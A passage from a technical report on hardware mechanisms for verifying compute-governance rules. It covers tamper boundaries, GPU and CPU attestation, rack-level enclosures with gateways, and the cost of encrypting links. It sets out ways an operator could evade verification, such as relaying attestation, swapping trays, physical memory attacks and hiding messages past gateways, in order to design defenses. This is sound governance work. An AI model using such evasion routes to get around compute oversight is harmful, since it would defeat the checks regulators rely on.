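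How much this helps depends on the rule. Licence checks on the die and location checks don't rely on the host, so they gain little. A signed record of what the operator ran gains the most, because a tampered host could leave instructions out of it.

Network cards and drives are the easiest parts to leave outside the tamper boundary because, as Gu and colleagues describe, the host in confidential computing usually encrypts data before passing it to them. The host processor and its memory are harder to leave out because they hold the encryption keys.

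### From power-on to a signed report

Nertney, Gu and colleagues, and Intel (2026) each describe part of what happens when a server starts up with confidential computing on. For an H100 server, the checks run roughly as follows:

1. The motherboard's firmware checks the signature on the program that loads the operating system. That program checks the core of the operating system, which checks the hardware drivers.
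2. The GPU's first security processor checks its own firmware. In some servers, a separate security chip checks it too.
3. The host creates a confidential virtual machine and assigns the GPU to it. This is a software computer whose memory the CPU encrypts, so the host's own operating system can't read it.
4. NVIDIA's driver, running inside the virtual machine, sends the GPU more firmware. The GPU checks NVIDIA's signature before running it.
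5. The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret, using a protocol called SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model). They derive 44 keys from it to protect different kinds of traffic.
6. The virtual machine sends the GPU a random number and gets back a signed report on the GPU's firmware and settings. Software in the virtual machine checks the GPU's certificates, asks an NVIDIA service whether any are no longer valid, and compares the report with NVIDIA's reference values.
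7. The CPU signs a second report, which identifies the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch. A remote verifier can then check the CPU's report and the GPU's report together.

In this sequence, the virtual machine checks the GPU, but the GPU does not check the host. That works well in a cloud, where the virtual machine belongs to a customer who wants an accurate result. In governed compute, it belongs to the operator, who could load software that skips the check or misreports the result.

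A remote verifier could avoid this problem by sending its own random number and checking the GPU's signature itself. This would show that the GPU was genuine and running approved firmware, but not what computations the host was sending to it. For that, the verifier needs the CPU's report on the software in the virtual machine.

### Why GPU confidential computing depends on the CPU

Gu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's confidential computing needs a CPU with a matching technology, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, to create the confidential virtual machine. The virtual machine holds the code and data before the GPU receives them, and it has the privileges needed to configure the GPU. Anyone who compromises the virtual machine has effectively defeated the GPU's protection too. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads across many servers, therefore treats the CPU as the "attestation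 trust anchor".

Blackwell keeps this arrangement. Its main improvement is that the GPUs can encrypt the NVLink traffic between them. H100s leave this traffic unprotected, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). In August 2025, NVIDIA listed confidential computing on the B200 for one GPU at a time (NVIDIA, 2025). By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid had tested it on eight GPUs together (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026).

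Asad and Grunseid, of Confidential.ai, ran the same server with confidential computing on and off. With well-configured software, a large language model ran about 1.5% slower on four GPUs and 3% slower on eight. Training on eight GPUs was 10% to 13% slower, entirely because the GPUs had to encrypt the data they exchanged.

Badly configured software lost 30% to 40% of its performance. Much of this loss comes from the host's commands to the GPU, each of which takes at least 12 microseconds longer with confidential computing on. In a test program that sent about 181 commands per step, confidential computing made each step take 2.4 times as long. When the program bundled the commands together, the slowdown was only 4%. These results suggest that the slowdown is no longer a good reason to avoid confidential computing, but they don't show that it is secure, because Asad and Grunseid assumed that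 it was and measured only performance.

Confidential computing also hides information that a governance rule might need. Nertney explains that the H100 disables its performance counters in confidential computing mode because they could reveal what a customer is running. If a rule used these counters to count operations, the GPU would need a way to sign and release a total without exposing details of the workload.

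The protection between the virtual machine and the GPU has gaps too. On an H100, Gu and colleagues found that the contents of control commands were encrypted but most of the accompanying bookkeeping data was not. A hostile host could follow the status of commands and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them. Gu and colleagues reported the gap to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the bookkeeping data. If the gap remains, a log of what the virtual machine sent isn't perfect evidence of what the GPU did.

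### Physical access to the host's memory

In 2025, university researchers showed that physical access to a server's memory can undermine the attestation of both the host and its GPUs, SecurityWeek reported. Intel replied in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks remain out of scope. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no mitigations.

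These replies are consistent with what Intel and AMD had said before, but they leave a gap in NVIDIA's protection. In 2023, Nertney said NVIDIA's goals for the H100 included protecting both the PCIe link and the host's memory against basic physical attacks. NVIDIA can encrypt what its GPU sends over PCIe, but it relies on the CPU makers to protect the host's memory, and Intel and AMD don't promise to stop such attacks.

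Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is the very threat secure enclaves are supposed to address. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) attributes this weakness to designers increasingly favouring low overhead, even when this weakens physical resistance. It concludes that anyone relying on attestation has to evaluate the machine's surroundings separately. A cloud customer can do this by deciding whether to trust the cloud company's buildings and staff, but that doesn't help when the cloud company is the suspected attacker.

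Verification tools built on these processors have the same weakness. For example, *Property Attestation for Large Generative Models* (2026) presents a way to use Intel's TDX and an H100 to prove properties of a model, but excludes physical attacks on memory connections and the swapping of GPUs. Those exclusions are reasonable for many commercial uses, but much less so for a treaty, under which the operator could have months alone with the server.

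A verifier who relies on this kind of attestation must therefore either put the host's memory inside the tamper boundary or use a design that doesn't require trusting the host.

### Enclosing the host

An enclosure and confidential computing can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. The enclosure keeps technicians away from the memory, while the CPU isolates the virtual machine from the rest of the host's software and reports what it loaded.

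Because the host and accelerators encrypt the PCIe traffic between them, designers could seal the CPU and its memory in one enclosure and each accelerator in another. This would avoid a single enclosure for eight B200s, which would have to remove about 8,000 watts of heat plus the host's, since each B200 in an eight-GPU server is rated at up to 1,000 watts. On a GB200 board, which already has a CPU beside the accelerators, a board-sized enclosure could be enough if it also covered the CPU's memory.

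The disadvantage is that the verifier still has to trust a large, complicated processor. Gu and colleagues cite a series of flaws that researchers have found in Intel's and AMD's technology, which the manufacturers have to fix with firmware updates. Some serious flaws can be exploited without physical access, as Petrie and Aarne note, so an enclosure doesn't protect against them.

### Leaving the host untrusted

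Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) show in *Ascend-CC* how an AI accelerator could operate without a trusted host. They modified the firmware and supporting software of Huawei's Ascend 910A, which has its own root of trust, without changing the hardware. They identified only two earlier designs that required no trust in the host, one of them Graphcore's.

In Ascend-CC, the model's owner and the data's owner each establish a key with the accelerator. They encrypt the model and data before the host receives them, and the host copies the ciphertext into the accelerator's memory. When the host gives the start command, the accelerator blocks the host's access to that memory, then checks that the operations the host has queued match the sequence the model's owner approved. It decrypts and runs the model only after this check. It encrypts the result before restoring the host's access.

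For Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, this generally slowed inference by less than 0.1%. For a model with 125 million parameters, the overhead was 16% with 50 tokens of input and 0.91% with about 2,000. Encryption takes up a larger share of the time when there is little else to compute. The smaller model also took 50% to 71% longer to set up, although loading it normally took only about a quarter of a second.

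These results are encouraging because access to the host's memory would reveal only ciphertext. But Dhar and colleagues tested only inference, one request at a time, on models small enough for a single accelerator. Large training runs use thousands of accelerators, which would have to exchange keys and encrypted data with each other. The design also does not address side-channel attacks and leaves plaintext in the HBM, so the package still has to resist tampering.

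Checking the queued operations could help governance because the accelerator could then record its work without relying on the host. But Ascend-CC protects the owners of models and data from a cloud company, and an operator that owns both the model and the data can approve any sequence. For governance, the accelerator would also have to sign the sequence for the verifier, and the operator would have to be unable to run work outside this mode undetected.

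*ccAI* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) instead puts a security controller on the PCIe link to examine every packet between the host and the accelerator. The controller blocks packets from unauthorised senders, decrypts and checks those carrying sensitive data, checks less sensitive commands for changes, and lets routine signals through.

The advantage of this approach is that the accelerator needs no security features for encrypting its own traffic. The prototype, built on a programmable chip, worked with five accelerators from NVIDIA, Tenstorrent and Enflame without changes to their hardware or drivers. Its low overhead depended on optimisations such as sending messages in batches and using the CPU's encryption hardware. Without these optimisations, responses took about nine times as long.

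ccAI still requires trust in the host, because a confidential virtual machine there handles the unencrypted data and shares keys with the controller. An attacker with access to the host's memory could therefore be as serious a threat as in NVIDIA's system.

Wang and colleagues propose sealing the controller, the accelerator and the link between them in a chassis with pressure and temperature sensors. The attestation report would include the sensor readings, so a remote user could see signs of tampering. This is close to what a governed accelerator needs, but their experiments measured compatibility and speed, not whether the sensors would detect tampering.

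| System | What the verifier has to trust | Must host memory be inside the boundary? | Reported slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA B200 with Intel TDX | GPU, CPU and virtual machine | Yes | 1–3% for well-configured inference, 10–13% for training |
| ccAI | Accelerator, controller, CPU and virtual machine | Yes | 0.05–5.67% for inference |
| Ascend-CC | Accelerator | No | Under 0.1% for Llama inference, up to 16% for a tiny model |

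The slowdowns come from different hardware and workloads, so they don't show which system is fastest. How much each system leaves to protect matters more. For signed records, leaving the host untrusted looks better in the long term because the boundary can stay close to the accelerator, but the accelerator's maker must write and sign new firmware. If NVIDIA won't do that, enclosing the host is more realistic for its existing GPUs.

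### What the management controller can do

A company with thousands of servers can't send someone to every machine that needs a restart, so technicians log in to each server's baseboard management controller (BMC), which has its own memory and network connection. Nertney explains that this lets them control the server as if they had plugged in a monitor and keyboard. They can also switch the power on and off, update firmware, check temperatures and list the installed parts. Nertney warns that this access can be "catastrophic" in the wrong hands, and in governed compute the operator has it as a normal part of maintenance.

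An H100 in confidential mode blocks the BMC from reaching customer data and gives it only basic information about the card's health. The BMC can still switch confidential mode on or off, but the change takes effect only after the GPU resets, and the GPU erases its memory before anyone can use it again. This makes the BMC more useful for disrupting a rule than for stealing model weights.

An operator could restart an accelerator to clear its operation count, unless designers stored the count where it survives a restart. The operator could also reinstall old firmware, which a verifier would have to detect from the attestation report.

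Putting the BMC inside the tamper boundary would protect its chip and firmware storage, but technicians would still need its network connection. Designers could limit that connection to a few commands, such as reading temperatures, restarting the server and installing approved firmware. The BMC could also keep a signed log of each restart and update, so that maintenance wouldn't be mistaken for tampering.

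### A replaceable home for governance functions

In some newer servers, a plug-in card built to the Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM) standard does the BMC's job. An operator can replace this card without replacing the motherboard. Petrie and Aarne note that the NVL72 uses a slightly smaller version with the same electrical connections. They suggest replacing the card with one that also serves as a guarantee processor.

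Such a card could store keys, deliver licences, record firmware changes and switch off a server that broke a rule. But it is off the main data path, so it would be poor at identifying what the accelerators were computing.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that the card might be able to read the accelerator's HBM over PCIe. This would give it much better information, but a sophisticated attacker might be able to falsify the data on its way to the card. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025, NVIDIA's confidential computing also blocked other companies' devices from reading the memory this way, so unless NVIDIA changed its design, an operator would have had to choose between confidential mode and letting the card inspect memory.

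If a card is easy to install, the operator could also easily remove it and put the ordinary card back after an inspection. To prevent this, the server would have to be designed not to start without an approved card, and the part that enforced this would need its own protection.

### Common ways to check firmware

A verifier checking a whole server has to deal with several manufacturers, each with its own keys and list of approved firmware. SPDM helps by giving devices from different companies a common way to identify themselves and report their firmware. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA helped start, is a small block that chipmakers can build into their processors. Anyone can examine its design, which should make it easier for rival states to accept than a secret one, but those states would still struggle to confirm that a finished chip matched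 the design.

Combined attestation of CPUs and GPUs had become more practical by June 2026. Intel's Trust Authority service can check a confidential virtual machine and up to eight H100 or B200 GPUs in one request. Intel checks the CPU's evidence and sends the GPUs' evidence to NVIDIA. At eight GPUs per request, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would need 1,250 requests, which seems manageable.

The combined report has sections for the virtual machine and the GPUs, but none for the BMC, network cards or drives. That may be enough for a cloud customer whose data is encrypted before it reaches the network or a drive. A verifier who relied on a network card to count operations, or on a BMC to log restarts, would need separate evidence that nobody had altered those parts.

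Intel also offers a way to check the GPU evidence locally, so attestation can continue if NVIDIA's attestation service fails, but the local software still gets its reference values and certificate revocation data from NVIDIA. An international agreement that used this system would let two US companies decide which hardware and firmware counted as genuine, and a rival state would have good reason to object.

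## The rack as one machine

In NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, the accelerators' fastest links to one another (NVLink) run through switches elsewhere in the rack, so a tamper boundary around the server leaves those links exposed. A boundary around the whole rack would also enclose the switches and their cables.

### Inside an NVL72

NVIDIA's *Hardware*, a guide to the company's own version of the GB200 system, lists 18 compute trays and nine switch trays, each about 4.4 centimetres tall. A compute tray holds four Blackwell accelerators and two Grace CPUs, for a total of 72 accelerators and 36 CPUs. A switch tray holds two NVLink switch chips. Each of these 18 chips has 72 ports, one for every accelerator, so any accelerator can reach any other through a single switch chip.

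The switch trays are computers with their own operating system, management controller and root of trust, and they run the software that controls the NVLink network.

At the back of the rack, cartridges of copper cable form a backplane that carries the NVLink traffic. A metal bar supplies the trays with direct current at about 50 volts, and vertical pipes called manifolds carry liquid to cold plates on the CPUs and accelerators. Fans cool everything else. The rack draws about 120 kilowatts, and each of its eight power shelves can take in 33 kilowatts, so any four could carry the load.

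According to Norton's *Case Study* (2025), ten compute trays sit above the nine switch trays and eight sit below, with power supplies at the top and bottom of the rack. The 27 trays therefore form a single block about 1.2 metres tall. An enclosure could surround just this block, leaving the power shelves and management switches outside, where technicians could service them without breaking a seal.

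### What enters and leaves

The NVLink backplane stays entirely inside the rack, but a lot of other things cross its edge.

| What crosses | In a GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|
| Cluster network | 72 ports, four on each compute tray, for traffic with other racks |
| Storage and management network | 72 ports on 36 BlueField-3 cards, which are network cards with their own processors |
| Remote management | Three ports on each compute tray, plus those on the switch trays, leading to two switches in the rack and from there to the hall |
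| Consoles | A serial port on each NVLink switch, and console access to the compute trays |
| Power | Alternating current to eight power shelves |
| Coolant | Liquid in and out through the manifolds |
| Air | Fans pull it through the trays |
| Parts | Trays, drives and cables that technicians remove or replace |

Airflow is the most awkward part of designing an enclosure. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) put the air-cooled share of a GB200 compute tray at 15% in *Vera Rubin*, a technical analysis of NVIDIA's newer rack. If air carried away 15% of the rack's 120 kilowatts and warmed by 10 °C on the way through, about 90,000 litres of it would have to pass through the enclosure every minute.

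The Vera Rubin NVL72 largely removes this problem because its compute trays are fully liquid-cooled and have no fans. An enclosure around those trays could have solid walls, with sealed openings for pipes, power and cables.

### The case for the rack

A rack can run a very large model by itself. The Vera Rubin NVL72 has 20.7 terabytes of HBM, according to NVIDIA. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up one terabyte at one byte per parameter, so they would fit about 20 times over. NVIDIA says the NVLink network lets the rack behave as "a single unified accelerator". If that is how operators use it, a verifier could also treat it as one device and check what goes in and out, without following the traffic among its 72 accelerators. The operation counts sent with each result would then need one entry per rack instead of one per accelerator.

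The second argument for sealing the whole rack is that the fastest links between accelerators stay inside the boundary. Encrypting or monitoring those links is the most demanding part of any design with a smaller boundary, and sealing the rack would make both unnecessary.

Racks also come in standard sizes. NVIDIA contributed the GB200 rack design to the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. Norton gives its dimensions as 600 millimetres wide, 1,068 deep and 2,236 tall, with an extension frame that adds 132 millimetres of depth. One enclosure design could fit thousands of these racks and cover a large share of the chips that matter, since Chu and colleagues say most of NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators go into racks of this type.

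A rack is heavy and needs liquid cooling and a very large power supply. Someone can carry an accelerator module out of a building in a bag, but moving a rack takes equipment and several people, and a camera would have a good chance of recording it.

### Pods with a gateway

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford has proposed a boundary of about this size. Harack and colleagues define a pod as dozens to hundreds of AI chips that operators use together for related work, such as training or running a model. They give NVIDIA's 72-accelerator rack as an example, and think companies may organise their workloads around whatever size the hardware comes in.

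Inspectors would check the hardware inside the pod and then monitor its physical integrity. All its outside traffic could go through a gateway machine, which would record a cryptographic commitment to each piece of data. A commitment is a short string that fixes what the data was without revealing it. If the operator later had to prove what the pod did, the operator could disclose the data in a secure facility, where the verifier's software would check it against the commitments.

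Like an Interlock on a board, the gateway doesn't require the accelerators to be trustworthy, so it could also work with older chips that have no governance features.

Harack and colleagues chose this size partly because traffic between pods is easier to record than traffic within them. An operator could in theory record commitments for every link in a data center, but they consider this impractical for the huge volume of data chips exchange within a pod. They cite calculations suggesting that running models needs very little bandwidth outside the pod, and that training methods may also work with less.

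A second gateway at the edge of the data center would record the same traffic. To hide a message digitally, the operator would then have to defeat at least two roots of trust, one in a pod's gateway and one in the data center's. This protection depends on good physical security, because an operator that could reach the hardware might bypass both.

The proposal also calls for a few feet of clear space around each pod. This would make it harder for nearby equipment to pick up stray signals, and it would let inspectors see every side. But data centers pack racks side by side. A gap of 0.9 metres between 0.6-metre-wide racks would make each row two and a half times as long and require longer network cables between racks. Operators would probably accept this more readily for a few sensitive racks than for thousands.

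Harack and colleagues leave open how large a pod can be while remaining governable. That depends on how much an operator could do inside one without sending anything suspicious through the gateway. Chu and colleagues give Rubin a peak speed of 3.5 × 10^16 four-bit operations per second. A rack of 72 would reach 10^26 operations in about 15 months at that speed, or in a little over three years at a more realistic 40% of peak. One rack is therefore a slow way to train a frontier model today, but each generation of chips shortens the time, so a limit on pod size would have to refer to computing speed rather than the number of accelerators.

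### Trays that slide out

A rack's weight protects the whole rack much more than the parts inside it. The coolant and NVLink connectors are at the back of each tray and join when a technician pushes the tray into place, so removing a tray mainly involves unplugging the network cables at the front and pulling it out. Each tray contains four accelerators, so an operator who wanted a few for a secret project wouldn't need to move the rack.

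The latest trays are also easier to take apart. According to Chu and colleagues, NVIDIA removed the internal cables from the Vera Rubin compute tray because workers easily damaged them. Parts now plug into a circuit board in the middle of the tray, which cut assembly time from two hours to five minutes. By July 2026, NVIDIA was quoting one minute. These are factory assembly times, but the same connectors should make it quick to open a tray and swap a part.

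The host's memory is one of those parts. The GB200 board has no sockets for it, whereas each Vera CPU has eight removable memory modules, or 288 in a full rack. Removable modules simplify repairs, but they also give the operator easier access to a component that a server's attestation may depend on.

An enclosure therefore has to control access to the individual trays. It could have a sensor on every tray or monitored doors across the front and back of the whole block. Harack and colleagues would want an inspector present whenever anyone worked on the hardware inside.

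Standard dimensions can also help an attacker, because an operator who removes a tray from a sealed rack can use it in an unsealed rack of the same design. A verifier also can't tell much about what is inside a rack by looking at the outside. Chu and colleagues explain that the largest cloud companies usually replace NVIDIA's management modules with their own, and that NVIDIA also lets customers change the BlueField card and the module that distributes power. A verifier would have to inspect each company's version. However, a slot that already accepts customers' management cards would be a convenient place for the governance card that Petrie and Aarne suggest.

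### Orders from outside

A sealed rack still depends on the operator for power, coolant and instructions. The operator's staff can manage the servers and the switch trays over the management network, and the switch trays' software controls the NVLink network.

A gateway that monitored only the cluster network would therefore miss at least two other routes in and out. The storage network has as many ports as the cluster network, and the management ports are slower but could still carry text, commands or small amounts of model data. Traffic through all these ports would have to pass through the gateway, which would also have to limit what managers could do. The serial ports are easier to secure because inspectors could cover and seal them.

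These connections weaken the claim that a rack is self-contained, but they don't make a rack boundary useless. Management and power connections cross smaller boundaries too, and so does NVLink. At rack level, designers can combine hundreds of ports into a few monitored connections. Doing the same for each of 18 trays would need 18 sets of equipment.

### Work that spans many racks

Frontier training uses far more than one rack. A planned national AI facility in Japan will have 27,500 Rubin accelerators, according to NVIDIA, enough to fill 382 racks. Google Cloud's service based on the Vera Rubin NVL72 can connect tens of thousands of accelerators at one site and nearly a million across several sites. A million would fill almost 14,000 racks. NVIDIA says its platform treats "the data center as the unit of compute, not the chip". That describes frontier training well, so a boundary around one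 rack is a poor fit for it.

Enforcing a limit on the total operations in a training run would still require the racks to share their counts with each other. The gateways could do this, as the guarantee processors do in flexHEG, but one compromised gateway could falsify the count for 72 accelerators.

Running a model also increasingly involves more than one rack. Chu and colleagues describe how operators can split the work, with some racks processing the user's prompt and others generating the answer. NVIDIA first considered putting the accelerators for these two jobs in the same tray, but by February 2026 it seemed set to offer the prompt-processing accelerators only in a separate rack. Its platform now includes five kinds of rack, including one for generating answers quickly, one for storing data and one full of CPUs for running AI agents' tools.

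A large model can still run entirely inside one NVL72, so a regulator could require this. The operator would lose some efficiency, but the gateway would have much less traffic to record. If the operator used the specialised racks instead, the intermediate results of every conversation would pass through the gateway, and the verifier would need evidence from several racks to reconstruct a single answer.

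### Fast networks larger than a rack

The fastest links stay inside the rack in NVIDIA's NVL72, but not in some competing systems, most clearly Google's TPUs. Google arranges its TPUs in cubes of 64, four chips along each edge, and puts one cube in each rack. Each chip has six direct connections to other chips. Copper cables connect chips within the cube, and optical fibres run from its outer faces to switches that join it to other cubes. Each of the six faces has 16 chips, so 96 of the cube's 384 connections leave the rack.

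A pod of Google's TPU v4 chips joins 64 of these racks, with 4,096 chips in total. A pod of Ironwood chips, which Google announced in 2025, joins 144 racks and 9,216 chips. Both pods are far larger than what Harack and colleagues call a pod. If only one rack were sealed, a quarter of its chips' fast connections would cross the boundary. Keeping all of those connections inside would mean sealing the whole pod, and therefore a hall.

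Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is closer to the size that Harack and colleagues have in mind. Its 384 Ascend accelerators fill 12 racks, with 32 in each, and another four racks contain switches. Traffic between the compute racks travels over optical fibre through the switch racks. A verifier could seal each rack and encrypt the fibre, or put one enclosure around all 16 racks. The second option would keep the fast network inside a single boundary, but a breach would expose all 384 accelerators.

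NVIDIA has also sold a version of the GB200 system that spans two racks. Chu and colleagues say it was for customers whose buildings couldn't handle more than 100 kilowatts in one rack. Each rack had 36 accelerators, with NVLink cables running between the two. With Vera Rubin, NVIDIA dropped this version and offers the large system only as a single rack. It also sells Rubin accelerators in groups of eight or four, and for these a rack simply holds several separate servers.

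So far, NVIDIA plans to put more accelerators in each rack. In March 2025, it announced Kyber, a denser rack intended for 2027 that would hold 144 accelerator packages. This would keep NVLink inside one enclosure but double the number of packages a breach exposes.

An agreement that required countries to seal each rack would treat very different machines as equal. A sealed rack would hold 72 accelerators in an NVIDIA system, 64 in a Google system and 32 in a Huawei system, and only the NVIDIA rack would contain the whole fast network. A better rule would define the boundary by the group of accelerators that share a fast network, and let the enclosure cover as many racks as that group needs. Google's largest pods would instead need encrypted links, or the boundary would have to be the hall.

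### What Vera Rubin's rack-wide protection covers

NVIDIA's confidential computing on Blackwell can encrypt NVLink traffic among up to eight accelerators, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain. The Vera Rubin NVL72 extends this to the whole rack. NVIDIA describes "a unified security domain" of 72 accelerators, 36 CPUs and the connections between them, and StorageReview reports that the system encrypts data in transit on every bus. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* covers a briefing in which an NVIDIA representative called the system the first trusted execution environment to cover a whole rack.

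This is useful for governance. If the encryption works as NVIDIA describes, an operator who reached the copper backplane would find only ciphertext. The verifier could also learn which accelerators and CPUs were working together.

Encrypting every link also weakens one of the main reasons for building a rack enclosure. The links would no longer need physical protection, so the physical boundary could shrink to the packages and whatever else holds unencrypted data. That may include the NVLink switches, since they can do arithmetic on the data passing through them. There are 36 of these chips, twice as many as in a GB200 rack, and if they handle unencrypted data, they need the same protection as the accelerators.

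The verifier would still have to confirm that all these chips belonged together. At a conference in June 2026, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) described the challenge of attesting dozens of accelerators, CPUs and switches as one system. They also raised the problem of binding separate components together to prevent relay and substitution. In a relay, a device passes the verifier's request to a genuine device somewhere else and returns that device's response. In a substitution, someone replaces one part with another that can also identify itself correctly. A Vera Rubin rack has 144 accelerators, CPUs and switch chips, and 144 valid signatures don't prove that they all came from the same rack.

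One of NVIDIA's newer options, Confidential Bare Metal, lets an AI company run and verify a dedicated machine itself while keeping the "infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary". But a regulator may need to check the AI company.

### Encryption doesn't reveal an open door

The threat model that Nertney and Mandakolathur published in August 2025 for Hopper and Blackwell still covers only basic physical attacks. It excludes sophisticated ones without defining them, so a buyer can't tell exactly which attacks NVIDIA promises to protect against.

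In the Vera Rubin NVL72, NVIDIA makes both the CPU and the accelerator, so it doesn't depend on Intel or AMD to protect the host's memory. A threat model for the full rack should therefore specify whether that protection holds against someone with access to the 288 memory modules.

Even with perfect encryption, the verifier would not know that someone had opened the rack. Suppose an operator pulls out a tray, replaces a part of its power supply and puts the tray back. The links are still encrypted and the chips still have their original keys and approved firmware, so they sign the same reports as before. The verifier might notice that four accelerators went offline for an hour, but a routine repair would look the same.

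To detect being opened, the rack needs battery-backed sensors on its doors or trays, and the sensors need their own protected key. If their readings went through the rack's ordinary management network, the operator could block a warning or replace it with an old report that everything was fine. Until an inspector had checked the rack, the enclosure could also withhold a key that the accelerators need to communicate. NVIDIA's encryption would then help enforce the physical boundary, because accelerators without the key couldn't rejoin the rack's network.

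## Links that cross the boundary

An accelerator needs data from outside, so every tamper boundary has openings for cables. Once data leaves the boundary, the operator can read, copy, change or redirect it. Designers therefore have to encrypt and authenticate each link that crosses the boundary, limit it, or let the verifier monitor it.

Encryption stops the operator from reading data sent over the link. Authentication lets the receiving device confirm that an approved device sent the data and that nobody changed it on the way. Both require a protected device with keys at each end.

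A bandwidth limit makes a link too slow to help anyone break the rule. For example, a console port running at a typical 115,200 bits per second would take about two months to send out a 70-gigabyte model. The same port could still leak a secret key almost instantly, so a bandwidth limit suits rules about large training runs better than rules about protecting small secrets.

Monitoring suits links that have to reach equipment without cryptographic keys, such as a customer's computer. A monitor between two encrypting devices can measure only the amount and timing of the traffic, so designers have to decide where encryption starts before deciding where to put a monitor.

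### How much data leaves each boundary

Chipmakers usually quote NVLink speeds with both directions added together, while network speeds count only one direction. The table below counts outgoing data only, in gigabytes per second for each accelerator. I've based it on the link speeds in

 the analysis by Chu and colleagues and on NVIDIA's specifications.

| Boundary | Main links that cross it | Blackwell (GB200 NVL72) | Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) |
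|---|---|---|---|
| Package | NVLink and the link to the CPU | 1,350 | 2,700 |
| Board | NVLink and the cluster network | 950 | 2,000 |
| Server | NVLink and the cluster network | 950 | 2,000 |
| Rack | The cluster network | 50 | 200 |
| Hall | Connections to other sites | Depends on the site | Depends on the site |

The package figures are upper limits, because each CPU serves two accelerators, which may have to share its bandwidth. The table leaves out the separate storage network, which adds as much as 25 gigabytes per second for each Rubin accelerator in NVIDIA's reference design.

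Expanding the boundary from the package to the server cuts the traffic crossing it by less than a third. Expanding it again to the rack cuts the remaining traffic by about 95% on Blackwell and 90% on Rubin. The rack's advantage is shrinking because, from Blackwell to Rubin, NVIDIA doubled the speed of NVLink but quadrupled the speed of the cluster network.

A hall can have far less outside bandwidth per accelerator than a smaller enclosure. If 10,000 accelerators shared one connection of 800 gigabits per second, each would get 0.01 gigabytes per second.

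These differences matter most for monitoring traffic, since encryption copes much better with high speeds. Recording everything one Rubin accelerator could send out of its rack would produce about 17 petabytes a day, so even at the rack boundary a verifier would have to store short fingerprints of the data or take samples.

### The arithmetic of encryption

Petrie and Aarne estimate how much work an H100 would need to do to encrypt its own traffic with AES-GCM, a standard method that encrypts and authenticates data together. AES with a 256-bit key applies 14 rounds of about four operations to the data, or roughly 50 operations per byte. Authentication adds about half as much again, for a total of 75. The share of the chip's arithmetic that encryption would take up is then:

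share = bytes per second × 75 ÷ operations per second

An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second. Its NVLink connections carry 900 gigabytes per second, counting both the data the chip would have to encrypt before sending and the data it would have to decrypt on receipt. At 75 operations per byte, this would take 900 × 10^9 × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15), or about 3%, of the chip's operations.

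The same sum for Rubin uses about 1.75 × 10^16 eight-bit operations per second, half of its four-bit speed:

| Traffic | H100, GB/s | Share of arithmetic | Rubin, GB/s | Share of arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 3,000 | 11% | 22,000 | 9.4% |
| NVLink | 900 | 3% | 3,600 | 1.5% |
| PCIe | 128 | 0.5% | 256 | 0.1% |

The PCIe line in Petrie and Aarne's paper repeats the HBM speed by mistake, but its 0.5% figure is correct for 128 gigabytes per second. The shares are lower on Rubin because it does arithmetic almost nine times as fast as the H100, while its links have sped up less.

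This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The circuits that multiply matrices for AI can't simply switch to running AES, so a chipmaker would add dedicated encryption hardware, which could be more efficient. Such hardware can also do most of the AES work before the data arrives, so it adds very little delay.

AES-GCM requires each message to use a number that the sender has never used before with the same key. A single repeat could let an attacker work out secret key material, so a device that lost track of the numbers it had used during a power cut would need a new key before it sent anything else.

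Petrie and Aarne suggest authenticating a pseudorandom sample of the traffic if an Interlock can't keep up with all of it. This would be much less demanding and could expose widespread forgery, but it wouldn't hide the data.

### Measured costs on Blackwell

The B200 benchmark by Asad and Grunseid measured the encrypted links as well as whole workloads. On four B200s, encryption cut NVLink bandwidth by 11% to 12% when the GPUs' dedicated copying hardware moved the data, and by 18% when their computing cores did. It slowed small messages more, raising their typical delay from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. In an all-reduce, where GPUs add up their results and each receives the total, speed fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, a 16% loss, although the paper reports it as about 10%.

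How much a whole workload slows down depends on how much its GPUs communicate. One model, run with part of each layer's work split between GPUs, slowed by 9% with 4,000 tokens of input and by 14.5% with 32,000. A different model, run without this kind of splitting, slowed by 11% at 4,000 tokens and 2% at 32,000. An operator can therefore reduce the slowdown by dividing the work between GPUs differently.

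Encryption slowed training by 24% with eight-bit numbers, compared with 13% with 16-bit numbers for a model of the same size. The GPUs finished the eight-bit calculations sooner but still had to exchange encrypted data, so communication took up a larger share of the time. Faster chips could have the same problem, even though encryption takes a smaller share of their arithmetic.

Encryption had the lowest overhead on PCIe in theory, but by far the largest in practice. In one test, copying data from the host to a GPU slowed from 51.6 to 3.5 gigabytes per second. Software on the host does the encryption, using only about one CPU core per GPU. The slowdown matters mainly when loading a model, because the weights stay in the GPU's memory afterward.

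Asad and Grunseid tested a single server, so their results don't show how much encrypting traffic between servers or racks would slow training. The 10% to 24% training slowdown for NVLink is well above the 1% to 2% in extra costs that Petrie and Aarne guess developers would normally tolerate. Some operators would accept that slowdown only if a regulation or treaty required it.

### How an encrypted cluster forms

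Whoever controls the encryption keys can also cap the size of a cluster. Petrie and Aarne describe how flexHEG devices could set up a cluster. Each device has a public key that anyone can use to encrypt messages to it, and a private key that only that device can use to decrypt them.

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others.
2. Each device's guarantee processor uses this map to list the devices it needs to send to.
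3. The guarantee processor obtains their public keys. It can ask an outside authority, which sends the keys with a certificate of approval and may set limits on time or bandwidth. Alternatively, it can look them up in a local table.
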